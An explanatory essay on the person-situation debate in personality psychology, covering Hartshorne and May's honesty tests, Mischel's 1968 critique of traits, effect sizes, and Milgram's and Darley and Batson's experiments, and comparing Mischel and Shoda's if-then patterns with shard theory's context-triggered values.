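# The person-situation debate, if-then personality signatures and the context-triggered values of shard theory

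## The dispute over traits and the claim of shard theory

The person-situation debate in personality psychology concerns how much people's behaviour depends on their lasting qualities and how much on the situations they are in. From the 1920s, researchers collected evidence that raised doubts about traits, but the open dispute began in 1968, when the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, and lasted into the 1980s. Mischel later developed a theory with Yuichi Shoda that personality shows in stable if-then patterns, in which a person consistently does one thing in one kind of situation and something else in another. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment, proposed a broadly similar theory. Their shard theory holds that human values are influences on decisions, and that particular contexts activate these influences.

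A ten-year-old girl copies answers during a school test when the teacher is out of the room, but she would not take money from a classmate's purse if she were left alone with it. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May put schoolchildren in situations much like these in the 1920s. One psychologist might conclude that people have more or less honesty, and that she has rather little, enough to keep her from taking the money but not from copying the answers. Another might conclude that she has no particular amount of honesty. Perhaps she is afraid of a bad mark and not tempted by money, so she will copy on the next test too and leave the next purse alone.

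Both readings fit everything she has done so far, but they predict different behavior in situations where nobody has watched her yet, such as a board game or a chore she says she has finished. If she has a weak trait of honesty, she should be dishonest more often than most of her classmates in most of these situations, but if her honesty follows a pattern tied to situations, whether she cheats at a board game depends on whether it feels to her like a test. One child cannot settle the matter, so psychologists compared many children, which required definitions and a measure.

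### Traits, consistency and stability

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, and people differ in its strength. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the simplest form of the idea, in which trait and behaviour correspond directly, so people with a more conscientious disposition behave more conscientiously. A child who is more honest than her classmates in one situation should then be more honest than they are in others. Trait researchers therefore looked for cross-situational consistency, which is how far people keep the same rank order on a behaviour from one kind of situation to another. An example is whether the children who are most honest on a spelling test are also the most honest when they could steal from a purse. Temporal stability is how far people keep the same rank order when the same kind of situation recurs,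 such as on spelling tests in March and May.

Psychologists express both as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. Suppose we rank five children from most honest (1) to least honest (5), once on a test and once with some coins left on a desk. For each child, we take the distance from the middle rank, 3, in each situation and multiply the two distances.

| Child | Rank on the test | Distance from middle | Rank with the coins | Distance from middle | Product |
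|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dan | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Eve | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 3. If the two orders had been identical, the products would have added up to 10, so the correlation is 3 divided by 10, or .3. Identical orders give a correlation of 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and a value near 0 means that knowing a child's place on the test doesn't help predict her place with the coins. Researchers normally use scores instead of ranks. They measure each child's distance from the average score and adjust for how widely the scores spread. Both methods start by subtracting the average for each situation, and much of the later argument depends on that step.

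Consistency and stability are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, pointed out that time always passes between one situation and another, and that no situation recurs exactly. A low correlation between test and coins might therefore reflect the change of situation, or it might only mean that children's conduct is erratic from week to week. One has to know how stable the conduct is over time to tell which.

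Consistency also depends on whether the researcher compares single occasions or averages. Diener and Larsen gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. The students recorded how they felt when the alarm sounded, 3,512 times in all. Single responses were seldom highly consistent between situations such as work and recreation, but average levels mostly were. The averages were also stable over time, with three-week stability correlations of .79 for pleasant feelings and .81 for unpleasant ones. These figures describe mood and should not be applied directly to honesty. Diener and Larsen had some reason to expect mood to be steadier than conduct, because the rewards and penalties specific to each situation affect what people do more than how they feel.

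### Three claims

These terms let us separate three claims that the debate often conflated: that behaviour varies with the situation, that people's rank order changes between situations, and that there are no broad traits. Because the claims sound like increasingly strong versions of one idea, it is easy to move from the mildest to the most radical without noticing that each step needs its own evidence.

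Behaviour clearly varies. William Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, reported that when people rate their own behaviour several times a day, the typical person varies more from occasion to occasion than people differ from one another on average. But this variation need not change how people rank against one another. Suppose each of the five children gets twenty chances to copy on a test and twenty chances to take coins. Ana copies 2 times, Ben 4, Cleo 6, Dan 8 and Eve 10, and each takes coins exactly half as often as they copy. The correlation between the two situations is a perfect 1, even though the change of situation halved the whole group's dishonesty.

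This confusion is easy to fall into, even in reference works. The encyclopedia entry *Cross-Situational Consistency* (Dixon-Palmer and Nave, 2017) defines its subject as the degree to which personality or behaviour remains similar across situations, which leaves open whether a person must stay similar from one situation to the next or only keep the same rank relative to other people. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a section of David Funder's textbook *The Personality Puzzle* (W. W. Norton), makes the distinction explicit. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, and trait theory requires only that talkative people remain more talkative than others in both places.

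Whether people change places from one situation to another is an empirical question. According to Fleeson, the studies that Mischel reviewed in 1968 consistently found correlations between situations no higher than about .3 to .4. So people do change places a good deal, and the claim about rank order is also true, as an empirical finding. Funder and Fleeson give opposite impressions of how much people change places. Funder expects the most talkative person at a party probably to be the most talkative in a queue too, while Fleeson says that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. At correlations of .3 or .4, Fleeson is closer to the truth. In the table above, where the correlation is .3, Ana drops from first place to third. Differences between people shrink and their order changes when the situation changes, but the differences do not vanish,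 which is a weaker but still important version of Funder's point.

The changes in rank order do not show that broad traits are absent. In the table, Ben is first or second in both situations and Eve is fourth or fifth in both, so in a sense Ben is the more honest child, even though the children's ranks change between situations. This could be luck with only two situations, but not with many, provided the correlations between situations are above zero on average. Mischel and Shoda accept that they are, and that averages over enough situations can then correlate very highly. Fleeson found that people's average behaviour in one week correlated about .9 with their average in another. The changes in rank would be much stronger evidence against broad traits if the correlations between situations were zero rather than low.

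The .9 is limited, however, because it comes from comparing one week with another, and most people's weeks contain much the same mix of situations. A girl who always copies on tests and never touches money will have a very stable weekly average if her timetable does not change. Stable averages show that people differ on the whole, which is enough for a trait by the definition above, but not that some inner quality of honesty operates on her regardless of where she is. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, identified this further assumption, that a person's basic qualities are independent of situations, as the core of the classic view, and rejected it.

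Brian Lakey's arithmetic makes it plain that all of these things can be present at once. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, takes three people and rates their anxiety in three situations: giving a speech, going on a first date, attending a funeral. The average of all nine scores is 5.9. Funerals average 7.3, and the distance between that and 5.9 is a situation effect. The second person averages 5.7 across the three situations, slightly below the overall 5.9, and that distance is a person effect. What remains is the person-by-situation effect:

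person-by-situation effect = score − person's average − situation's average + overall average

At the funeral the second person scores 5, which gives 5 − 5.7 − 7.3 + 5.9 = −2.1. She is about two points calmer there than we would expect from her general level and the general effect of funerals. We have only one score per situation, so we would need her scores at more funerals to tell whether this is a lasting feature of hers or was particular to that day.

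Situation effects correspond to the claim that behaviour varies, person effects to broad traits, and person-by-situation effects roughly to changes in rank order. The last match is only rough because the formula also counts cases where gaps between people narrow without anybody changing places, as in the example of the halved dishonesty. One effect can be large without the others being zero. Lakey reports that in 22 samples Endler and Hunt collected in the 1960s, person-by-situation effects accounted for 17% of the variance in anxiety, person effects for 8% and situation effects for 7%. Participants filled in a questionnaire about situations such as setting off on a long car journey, so the figures describe how people think they react. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the view that only the person matters or that only the situation does.

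Many psychologists argued as though they had to choose between the person and the situation. Mischel blames a zero-sum picture in which any influence granted to the situation had to be taken from the person. On that picture, doubting broad traits meant doubting personality, and Mischel complains that most of his colleagues read the 1968 book this way. Funder reads it this way too when he summarises its view of how important personality is as "not much". This reading leaves out stable differences in how people respond to particular situations. In Mischel's example, one man is aggressive towards people over whom he has power and unusually friendly towards people who have power over him, while another man does the reverse. Their average aggressiveness may be identical, in which case no broad trait of aggressiveness separates them. Yet if each keeps to his pattern, they plainly have different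 personalities.

Researchers still argue about broad traits. The 2023 review *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in the Study of the Personality-and-Culture Relationship* says it is often argued that only contextualised traits exist, such as conscientiousness at work or conscientiousness at home. It also cites the reply that it makes no sense to accept these traits and deny a general conscientiousness common to them. The reply seems right about averages, because if people who are careful at work tend even slightly to be careful at home, there is a general difference between people. But the reply doesn't settle whether one cause produces the care in both places or several causes happen to go together, and shard theory makes a claim about which it is.

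### What shard theory claims

Pope and Turner start from reinforcement learning, in which reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, and from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, uses friendship as its example. A friend smiles, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the learning process strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Similar events leave behind a shard, a set of computations that a certain context activates. When the friend is nearby, the friendship shard pushes the person towards spending time together again. Shard theory defines a value as a contextual influence on decision-making, which is much broader than the everyday sense and includes a child's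 pull towards fruit juice.

The person-situation debate is relevant to shard theory because both concern whether a mind can be stable without dispositions that operate in every situation. Mischel and Shoda answered that it can. In their theory, the stable thing is a system that interprets situations and responds to what they mean to the person, so behaviour varies in a regular way. Shard theory gives the same kind of answer, in which the shards persist while the context determines which of them are active. On this account, the girl with the test and the purse would have one history of reinforcement around marks and another around other people's money, with no single level of honesty underlying both.

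Shard theory predicts low correlations in behavior across situations, but so does a trait theory that allows for noise and the influence of circumstances, so the low correlations alone don't favor shard theory. Contextually activated values also need not be narrow. The context that activates a shard might be as specific as an unguarded answer sheet or as general as the presence of other people. In the second case, an observer using a questionnaire would probably find something that looked very much like a trait.

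Mischel and Shoda's theory is a precursor of shard theory only in that it is an earlier idea of similar form. Pope and Turner do not cite Mischel in the main text or appendices of their 2022 post, and a similarity between two theories is not evidence that one influenced the other.

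## Tests of children's honesty in different settings

American schools in the 1920s taught honesty mostly by precept, having children recite the catechism and read moral stories. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May doubted teachers' assumption that these lessons strengthened a single quality, which children would carry to the playground and later into business. Between 1925 and 1930 they directed the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, in which they gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal and secretly recorded what the children did. They published the results on dishonesty in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), the first of three volumes.

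The volume covers 10,865 pupils, who each spent about four hours on the tests. *Character Education in the United States* (Fairchild, 2006) reprints the list of the 23 groups they came from. The groups included a suburb of 10,000 people with some very rich and some very poor families, a mid-western city of 200,000, private schools, an orphanage, and a school in a crowded city district where most families were recent immigrants. Many pupils were in grades five to eight, about ten to fourteen years old. The sample was so mixed that low correlations are unlikely to be the result of the children being too much alike.

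### The tests

Hartshorne and May drew up ten rules for a good test. Among other things, the situation had to be natural and arouse no suspicion, every child needed the same chance to cheat, and the temptation could not exceed what children meet in ordinary life. The result had to show how much a child cheated, as well as whether the child cheated. Examiners also had to avoid deceiving the children. Hartshorne and May admitted that no technique met all ten rules, and it is hard to see how anyone could test honesty secretly without some deception.

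Hartshorne and May abandoned one method of detecting copying. The examiners handed out two versions of a test that looked identical but differed slightly, so that no child sat next to anyone with the same version. A child who copied would therefore copy wrong answers. But even with the seating plan and a pair-by-pair comparison of the papers, Hartshorne and May could not be sure who had copied.

The "duplicating technique" worked better. Pupils took, for example, a 120-item vocabulary test, writing the number of the right synonym in the margin. The examiners collected the papers and recorded every answer exactly. At a later session they returned the originals with an answer key and let the pupils mark their own work unsupervised. The examiners then compared the papers with the record, and each child's score was the number of answers he or she had changed or added.

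In other tests, children had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut, which they were unlikely to do without peeping. For one wooden block puzzle, Hartshorne and May put the odds of succeeding three times in a row by chance at 1 in 4,096, or 1 in 16 for each attempt. A single success might be luck, but a child who succeeded three times had almost certainly peeped.

To test stealing, the examiners gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime. They showed the class another puzzle that needed a dime, but did not ask anyone to solve it and said nothing about the coins in the boxes. The pupils then returned their boxes to a large container at the front. Numbers on the boxes matched the seating plan, so the examiners could tell who had kept the dime. Hartshorne and May wanted a child in a stealing test to feel that the money belonged to a particular person or institution, and that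 taking it was more than a clever trick. A loose dime in a puzzle box may not have given every child that feeling.

The lying tests were simpler. The examiners asked the children whether they had cheated on the earlier tests, and put questions about approved and disapproved conduct that tempted a child to claim to be better than he was. The whole battery offered these opportunities:

| Behaviour | Setting or object | Opportunities |
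|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Classroom work | 22 |
| Cheating | Athletic contests | 4 |
| Cheating | Party games | 2 |
| Cheating | Schoolwork done at home | 1 |
| Stealing | Money | 2 |
| Stealing | Small articles | 1 |
| Lying | Questions a child could answer falsely | 46 |

### Low correlations and the doctrine of specificity

Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* reports correlations between the different measures ranging from −.003 to .312. At a correlation of .3, near the top of that range, if half the children cheat on each of two tests, 65% of those who cheat on the first will also cheat on the second, compared with 35% of those who don't. Tests of the same kind correlated more strongly. Children who misused the answer key on one classroom test tended to misuse it on another, and the correlation fell as the tests became less alike.

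Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait, and that both are "specific functions of life situations". They called this the doctrine of specificity. Whether a child cheats depends, they argued, on the nature of the situation, on what the child has already learned in similar situations, and on how well the child understands what the behaviour implies. The last two factors belong to the child, so the doctrine leaves more room for the person than the word "situation" suggests. Shard theory also explains conduct by what people learned in similar contexts.

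Hartshorne and May's conclusion went further than their evidence in one respect. They said they had measured deception only in the types of situation they studied, yet they also declared that no one is honest or dishonest by nature. Some of their own results seem to conflict with that claim. More intelligent children were more honest, and deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour. They suggested that children inherit something like a low resistance to temptation, which sounds like a broad disposition. A defender of specificity could answer that most of the tests were classroom tests, and that a child who knows what the words on a test mean has less reason to change her answers. That might explain the link with intelligence, and perhaps part of the family resemblance.

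Theodore Newcomb found similarly low correlations in 1929, though he studied extraversion rather than honesty and staged no temptations. At a summer camp for 51 boys with behaviour problems, staff kept daily records of conduct expected to reflect extraversion or introversion, such as how much a boy talked at meals. Behaviours that were supposed to express the same trait correlated only about .14 on average.

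### Did the tests miss a general honesty?

Gordon Allport, a leading trait theorist, objected in 1937 that Hartshorne and May had decided for the children which acts belonged together. Krahe gives the example of a child who lies to escape a punishment but does not steal from a classmate, because she has plenty of pocket money. If she responds in the same way whenever such situations arise, calling her inconsistent would be wrong.

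Allport also pointed out that a correlation describes a group. Krahe imagines four people, two of whom behave much the same in both situations while the other two change dramatically. The rank order shifts and the correlation drops, even though half the group behaved consistently. Both objections are sound, but they show only that children might be consistent in their own terms. Finding out whether they are requires evidence of how each child behaves when the same situation recurs.

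Other critics kept the correlations and asked whether they were really too low for a general trait. In 1934 Julius Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, addressed this in *General and Specific Factors in Character* with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman had devised. Suppose that four tests have only one thing in common, a general factor, and that test 1 depends on it with strength a₁, test 2 with strength a₂, and so on. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their strengths, for instance r₁₂ = a₁a₂, and it follows that

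r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

because both sides equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. Spearman's criterion checks whether the difference between the two products is close to zero. If the strengths are .6, .5, .4 and .3, the correlations between the tests lie between .12 and .30, and both products come to .036. Correlations as low as those of Hartshorne and May are therefore compatible with a general factor on which each test depends rather weakly.

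Maller found a common factor that extended beyond honesty to the Inquiry's tests of helpfulness, self-control and persistence. In one persistence test, an examiner read the class an adventure story up to its climax, then handed out the ending in print that became increasingly hard to read, with words run together and capitals in the wrong places. The factor therefore links giving up on such a story with changing answers on a vocabulary test. But a common factor need not reflect a single cause, because the correlations can satisfy the same equation if each test draws on many small dispositions and the sets overlap. Maller's result would fit shard theory about as well as it fits a theory of broad traits.

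In *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton reanalyzed the honesty data. Some of the tests were unreliable, so a child's score depended a good deal on chance, which lowers the correlation between two tests even when they measure the same thing. Burton concentrated on the more reliable tests and found some generality. Children differ somewhat in how honest they are overall, but not enough to divide them into honest and dishonest groups.

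J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley argued in 1983 that psychologists were wrong to compare single tests. One test is a poor sample of a child's conduct, much as one question is a poor sample of what a pupil knows, and batteries of tests correlate far more strongly. If single tests correlate .2 with one another, two batteries of nine tests each should correlate about .7.

Rushton and colleagues could cite the Inquiry's own tests of helpfulness. In one, each child received a pencil case with ten articles in it and could anonymously give any of them to children who had none. The examiners used secret marks on the articles to identify who had given what. Pairs of helpfulness tests correlated only about .2 on average, but the combined score on a battery of five correlated .61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

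The arithmetic is correct, but what a total measures depends on which tests go into it. Of the 29 opportunities to cheat, 22 were in classroom work, so a total would mainly rank children by how much they cheat at schoolwork. It could do that very reliably and still be a poor guide to what they do at parties or in sport. There would be better evidence for a broad trait of honesty if children's scores on a set of classroom tests predicted their scores on a set of tests given elsewhere. Even then, averaging would be little use to a teacher who wanted to know whether a particular child would keep a dime on a given occasion.

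### Adults who roll dice in private

Much recent work on cheating uses adults, and tasks in which the experimenter cannot tell who cheated. In an experiment by Fischbacher and Heusi (2008), participants rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. The experimenters could not check individual reports, but they could estimate how much lying went on by comparing all the reports with how often each number should come up. About 20% of inexperienced participants lied as much as they could and 39% were entirely honest. Many of the others lied but did not report the number that paid the most.

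Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed the raw data of 16 studies, with 5,002 responses in all, to see whether measured traits predict cheating of this sort. In these studies people gave only a yes or a no, for instance to the question whether they had rolled a four, and a yes earned money. Let d be the share of people who would say yes whatever they rolled, and p the chance of an honest yes. Then

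share of yes answers = d + (1 − d) × p

In one study, an honest participant had a 25% chance of answering yes, and half the participants said yes, so d was one third. Across all 16 studies, Heck and colleagues estimated d at about 26%.

The participants had also filled in a questionnaire on Honesty-Humility, one of the six traits in the HEXACO model of personality. The trait covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People one standard deviation below average on it (about one person in six scores lower still) had an estimated 38.1% probability of cheating, compared with 14.8% for people one standard deviation above average. None of the other five HEXACO traits clearly improved the prediction, not even conscientiousness.

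Predicting dishonesty from a questionnaire that asks about dishonesty is somewhat circular. One item asks whether the person would steal a million dollars if there were no chance of being caught. But the items on modesty predicted cheating about as well as the items on fairness, so the direct questions about dishonesty do not explain the whole link. The link was also no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between questionnaire and task, so people do not seem to have been merely trying to live up to answers they had just given.

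These results are hard to reconcile with the strict form of the doctrine of specificity. If honesty had no general component, a person's views on luxury goods shouldn't help predict whether that person will lie about a die roll. The effect converts very roughly to a correlation of .3, which is near the top of the range that Hartshorne and May found between their tests. It also falls within the limit of about .3 to .4 that Mischel's 1968 review made famous. A broad trait seems to influence conduct, but it leaves most of the differences in conduct unexplained.

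The 16 studies don't show whether those remaining differences follow a pattern, because nearly every participant did one task once. A group of 147 people did the task twice, but only the odds of an honest win changed between the two attempts. Someone who lies about a die roll may be scrupulous about expenses at work, and these data would not reveal it. Dice are also a poor tool for tracking one person across different temptations, because the experimenter never knows whether a given yes was a lie or a lucky roll. The duplicated vocabulary papers of the 1920s were better for this because they gave every child a score.

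### Conduct without its reasons

Secret tests record what people do when they believe nobody will find out, which a questionnaire cannot do. Hartshorne and May found no specific relation between an individual child's knowledge of right and wrong and what the child did. They remarked that a boy might talk one way in Sunday school, another way at dinner and a third way in the alley, and never mix them up. If they had only asked children about honesty, they would mostly have heard what children say in Sunday school.

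A changed answer does not show why the child changed it, and Hartshorne and May deliberately set motives aside as a separate problem. Suppose two children each alter six answers, one because she dreads showing her father a bad mark and the other because everyone around her is doing it. They get the same score. If each then finds a dime in a box and no classmate is taking one, neither has her old reason to be dishonest. At a party where the others are cheating at a game, the second child will probably join in and the first may not. The correlations between tests reflect such changes in children's relative honesty but cannot be used to identify the cause.

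A single round of tests also can't show whether a child's pattern will last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), the philosopher John Doris doubts that most people have virtues that hold across widely different situations, but accepts "local" traits confined to narrow ones. The girl who copies on tests but doesn't steal from purses would have two such traits only if she behaved the same way next term.

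## Mischel's 1968 review and the size of trait and situation effects

By the 1960s, psychologists had been looking for broad traits for forty years, and the low correlations in the 1928 honesty data no longer looked peculiar to children or to cheating. In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel reviewed the results for one characteristic after another. According to *Rotter and Mischel*, a textbook chapter from Bay Path University, he found that intellectual characteristics such as academic ability and cognitive style were generally consistent across situations, but there was little evidence of consistency in attitudes, moral behaviour, dependency, aggression or tolerance.

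### The personality coefficient

Mischel suggested the term "personality coefficient" for the correlations between .20 and .30 that recurred in this research. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) quotes the original passage, which makes a narrower claim than people usually attribute to it. The coefficient is the correlation between a trait inferred from a questionnaire and something measured by other means, such as behavior. Mischel excluded correlations between questionnaires, which he acknowledged were often much higher.

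The figure was originally the typical correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour. People later called it an upper limit, which the psychologist Richard Nisbett raised to .40 in 1980, and also applied it to the correlation between behaviour in two situations. The two correlations happen to fall in much the same range, but they measure different things. A badly written questionnaire could fail to predict very consistent behaviour. Funder grants that Mischel was right about the state of the evidence, since questionnaires dominated personality research so thoroughly that few data on behaviour existed to test his claim.

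### Wrong methods or wrong assumptions

Most personality psychologists responded to the low correlations by calling for better measurement, treating the variation between situations as noise that they could average away. Mischel recalled in 2004 that he had made the more upsetting proposal that researchers had been looking in the wrong places, because they relied on the untenable assumption that people's behaviour directly mirrors their traits in nearly every situation.

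Mischel saw no theoretical reason to expect people to behave consistently across situations. A sarcastic remark from an employer does not mean the same as one from a younger brother, and answering back has different consequences. Someone who reacted identically to both would be responding badly to at least one of them. On this view, some inconsistency is a form of competence, because people who notice fine differences between situations adapt better.

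This argument does not depend on whether the coefficient is .20 or .40. The coefficient does not prove it, because we would expect low correlations both if people discriminate finely between situations and if the measures were poor. To tell these explanations apart, researchers had to show that the variation was regular, which nobody had done in 1968.

In the book, Mischel concluded that the concept of traits as broad dispositions was untenable because nobody had demonstrated highly general consistencies in behaviour, with the possible exception of intelligence. Readers often thought he went further. Cook (2013) notes that people have described the book as arguing that there is no such thing as personality, and lists among its conclusions that people are not consistent over time. The latter claim is hard to reconcile with Bay Path University's account, in which Mischel held that past behaviour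 predicts present behaviour reasonably well as long as the environment has not changed much.

Mischel begins the conclusion of his retrospect with a question that a student reported from a state licensing examination: which psychologist does not believe in personality? The correct answer was Mischel. He then quotes the 1968 book's description of global traits as "excessively crude, gross units" and writes that he would not change those conclusions. He accepts the examiners' answer if "personality" means broad traits described without reference to situations. But he also accepts that some people are, on the whole, more sociable or more punctual than others, and he says the book's main message was the need to bring the situation into the study of personality. Readers were not entirely to blame for thinking he rejected personality altogether. Mischel says that alternatives to traits were only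 beginning to emerge in 1968, so the book's criticism of traits was much easier to see than its plan for replacing them.

### What a correlation of .30 is worth

Much of the reaction to the book turned on whether .30 is a small number. Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin offered a way to picture it in 1982, the binomial effect size display. Suppose 200 people fill in a questionnaire on sociability, and we divide them at the middle into a more sociable and a less sociable hundred. Exactly half of the 200 go to a party on Friday. If the questionnaire were worthless, we would expect 50 from each group. With a correlation of .30, we get the same 65 to 35 split as with two tests of cheating:

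| | Go to the party | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| More sociable half | 65 | 35 |
| Less sociable half | 35 | 65 |

When both divisions are even, the correlation r is the difference between the two shares, .65 − .35 = .30. The share in the upper group is therefore .50 + r/2. Someone who bets that the more sociable people will go and the others will stay wins 130 of 200 bets, compared with about 100 by guessing. At a correlation of .40, the bettor wins 140.

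The display overstates how well the questionnaire predicts behaviour in some cases. Suppose only 20 of the 200 people go to the party. A correlation of .30 then means that 19 of them come from the more sociable half and one from the other. Predicting that all the sociable people will go, and nobody else, would be right for only 118 people, while predicting that everybody will stay at home would be right for 180. The display also treats people as either high or low. If sociability and the behaviour both vary continuously and follow bell curves, dividing each at the middle gives a split of about 60 to 40.

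Critics of traits often squared the correlation instead, which turns .30 into 9% of the variance and makes the effect look negligible. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call this misleading and recommend comparing an effect with familiar ones or working out its practical consequences. Funder's textbook for W. W. Norton gives the example of altitude and temperature, which few people would call unrelated even though the correlation between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature is only −.34.

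A single cause can rarely correlate much more strongly than this with a behaviour, because behaviour usually has several causes. If k independent causes of equal strength add up to determine a behaviour completely, each correlates 1/√k with it, which is .50 for four causes, about .41 for six and about .30 for eleven. Whether somebody goes to a party might easily depend on six things, including tiredness, money and who else is going. A real trait could therefore correlate only .30 or .40 with a single act. This doesn't show that traits are real, since the same arithmetic applies to a habit confined to parties.

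### Obedience at Yale

The case against traits came to be called the situationist argument. Funder's textbook sets it out in three steps: personality predicts behaviour only up to a low limit, so situations matter more, and so everyday judgments of character are mostly mistaken. Much of the second step's appeal came from a few striking experiments in social psychology.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the best known of these experiments. Forty men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory and learning. Each drew lots with an accomplice posing as another participant, and the draw was rigged so that the real participant was always the "teacher". The experimenter strapped the accomplice, the "learner", into a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer in a word test, the teacher had to press a switch that supposedly gave the learner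 an electric shock, 15 volts stronger each time. The labels on the 30 switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", except that the last two were marked only "XXX". The final switch was 450 volts.

The learner received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher objected, the experimenter gave up to four replies in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

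Milgram had asked fourteen psychology students to predict what a hundred Americans would do. On average they thought 1.2 of the hundred would continue to the end, and the highest prediction was three. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 did. The other 14 all went to at least 300 volts. Five stopped there, four stopped after one more shock, and five stopped between 330 and 375 volts. Many of the men, including some who obeyed to the end, sweated, trembled and stuttered.

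The students' predictions are good evidence that people can badly underestimate a situation's effect on behaviour. Funder doubts that they always do. If they did, he argues, we would constantly be surprised at how easily we change the behaviour of our children or spouses, but we are more often surprised when large efforts achieve little.

We cannot estimate the size of the situation's effect from a single condition in which 65% obey, because we need other conditions to compare it with. Milgram ran many variations, which Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled in *Meta-Milgram*. Across 21 conditions with 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts. In the standard version, where the participant could hear the learner scream from the next room, 25 in 40 did so. The rate fell to 9 in 40 when the experimenter left and could be reached only by phone. It was 37 in 40 when the participant only read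 out the words and another man gave the shocks, and 1 in 40 when participants chose the voltage themselves.

### A seminary student in a hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied helping in a setting modelled on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Students at a theological seminary in Princeton had to walk to another building and give a short talk, either on the parable itself or on a topic unrelated to helping. Darley and Batson told some that they were late, some that they were on time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped by the side of the path.

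Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. The rates were 63% among the unhurried, 45% among those who were on time and 10% among those in a hurry. Given these totals, the percentages must stand for 5 out of 8, 10 out of 22 and 1 out of 10, so the famous contrast between 63% and 10% is based on 18 people.

The study is also famous for finding that thinking about the Good Samaritan made no difference to whether students helped, but this finding is weaker than the one about hurry. Among the students who were to speak on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 40 could easily miss a real effect of that size. The students' religious outlook did not predict who would help either, though among those who stopped, it was related to how they helped.

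Stanford SPARQ, a centre that summarises behavioural research for practical use, attributes the effect of hurry to conflicting goals. A person short of time has to choose between helping and something else, and may also notice less. If so, a student who walked past might have been trying to keep his word to the people waiting for him, and might have cared about strangers no less than anyone else.

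### Converting situation effects into correlations

If a trait accounts for 9% of the variance in behaviour, the other 91% combines the effect of the situation with those of other traits, people's particular reactions to particular situations, measurement error and luck. The situation's effect therefore has to be measured separately. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer compared the two directly by converting the results of famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations, the statistic critics had used to argue that traits were weak.

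| What the experiment varied | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for calling a dull task enjoyable | Change of attitude to the task | −.36 |
| Hurry | Helping | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Isolation of the learner | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the experimenter | Obedience | .36 |

A minus sign means that as the first variable rose, the second tended to fall, so people in more of a hurry tended to help less. All five values are close in size to the supposed ceiling for traits.

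Correlations calculated from the published head counts are similar to Funder and Ozer's. For the seminary students, the correlation between hurry and helping is −.37. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 bystander experiment, participants heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. The correlation between the number of listeners and helping is −.38. In the obedience studies, 26 of 40 men continued to the final shock when the learner was out of sight and did not cry out, and 12 of 40 did so when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate, a correlation of .35. Comparing the experimenter's presence with his absence gives .40. The two obedience correlations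 differ somewhat from the published .42 and .36, probably because Funder and Ozer used different conditions or measured how far each man went.

Anyone who dismisses traits because their correlations stop at .40 must therefore dismiss Milgram's findings too. This defeats the second step of the situationist argument, but it does not show that persons and situations matter equally, because the size of a situation effect depends on which situations the experimenter compares. For Milgram's two most extreme conditions, in which 37 of 40 men and 1 of 40 went to the end, the correlation is .90. Researchers can make situations as extreme as ethics and their ingenuity allow, but they cannot make the people they study differ more than they already do. There may therefore be no general answer to which matters more.

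Funder and Ozer also chose experiments that were famous partly because their effects were large. In 2003, F. D. Richard and colleagues reviewed a century of social psychology and found an average correlation of .21, with about two thirds of the effects between .06 and .36. Some of these findings are differences between groups of people, such as women smiling more than men (.23) or married people being more satisfied with life (.14). The average is therefore better read as the size of a typical finding in social psychology than as the typical effect of a situation, which is how Funder's textbook presents it. Most classic situation effects are well above .21, and Funder and Ozer warned in 2019 that correlations of .40 or more in psychology are likely to be gross overestimates that large samples will rarely reproduce. Several values in their own 1983 table may be overestimates too, since they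 come from groups of 40 people or fewer.

### How a strong situation leaves room for the person

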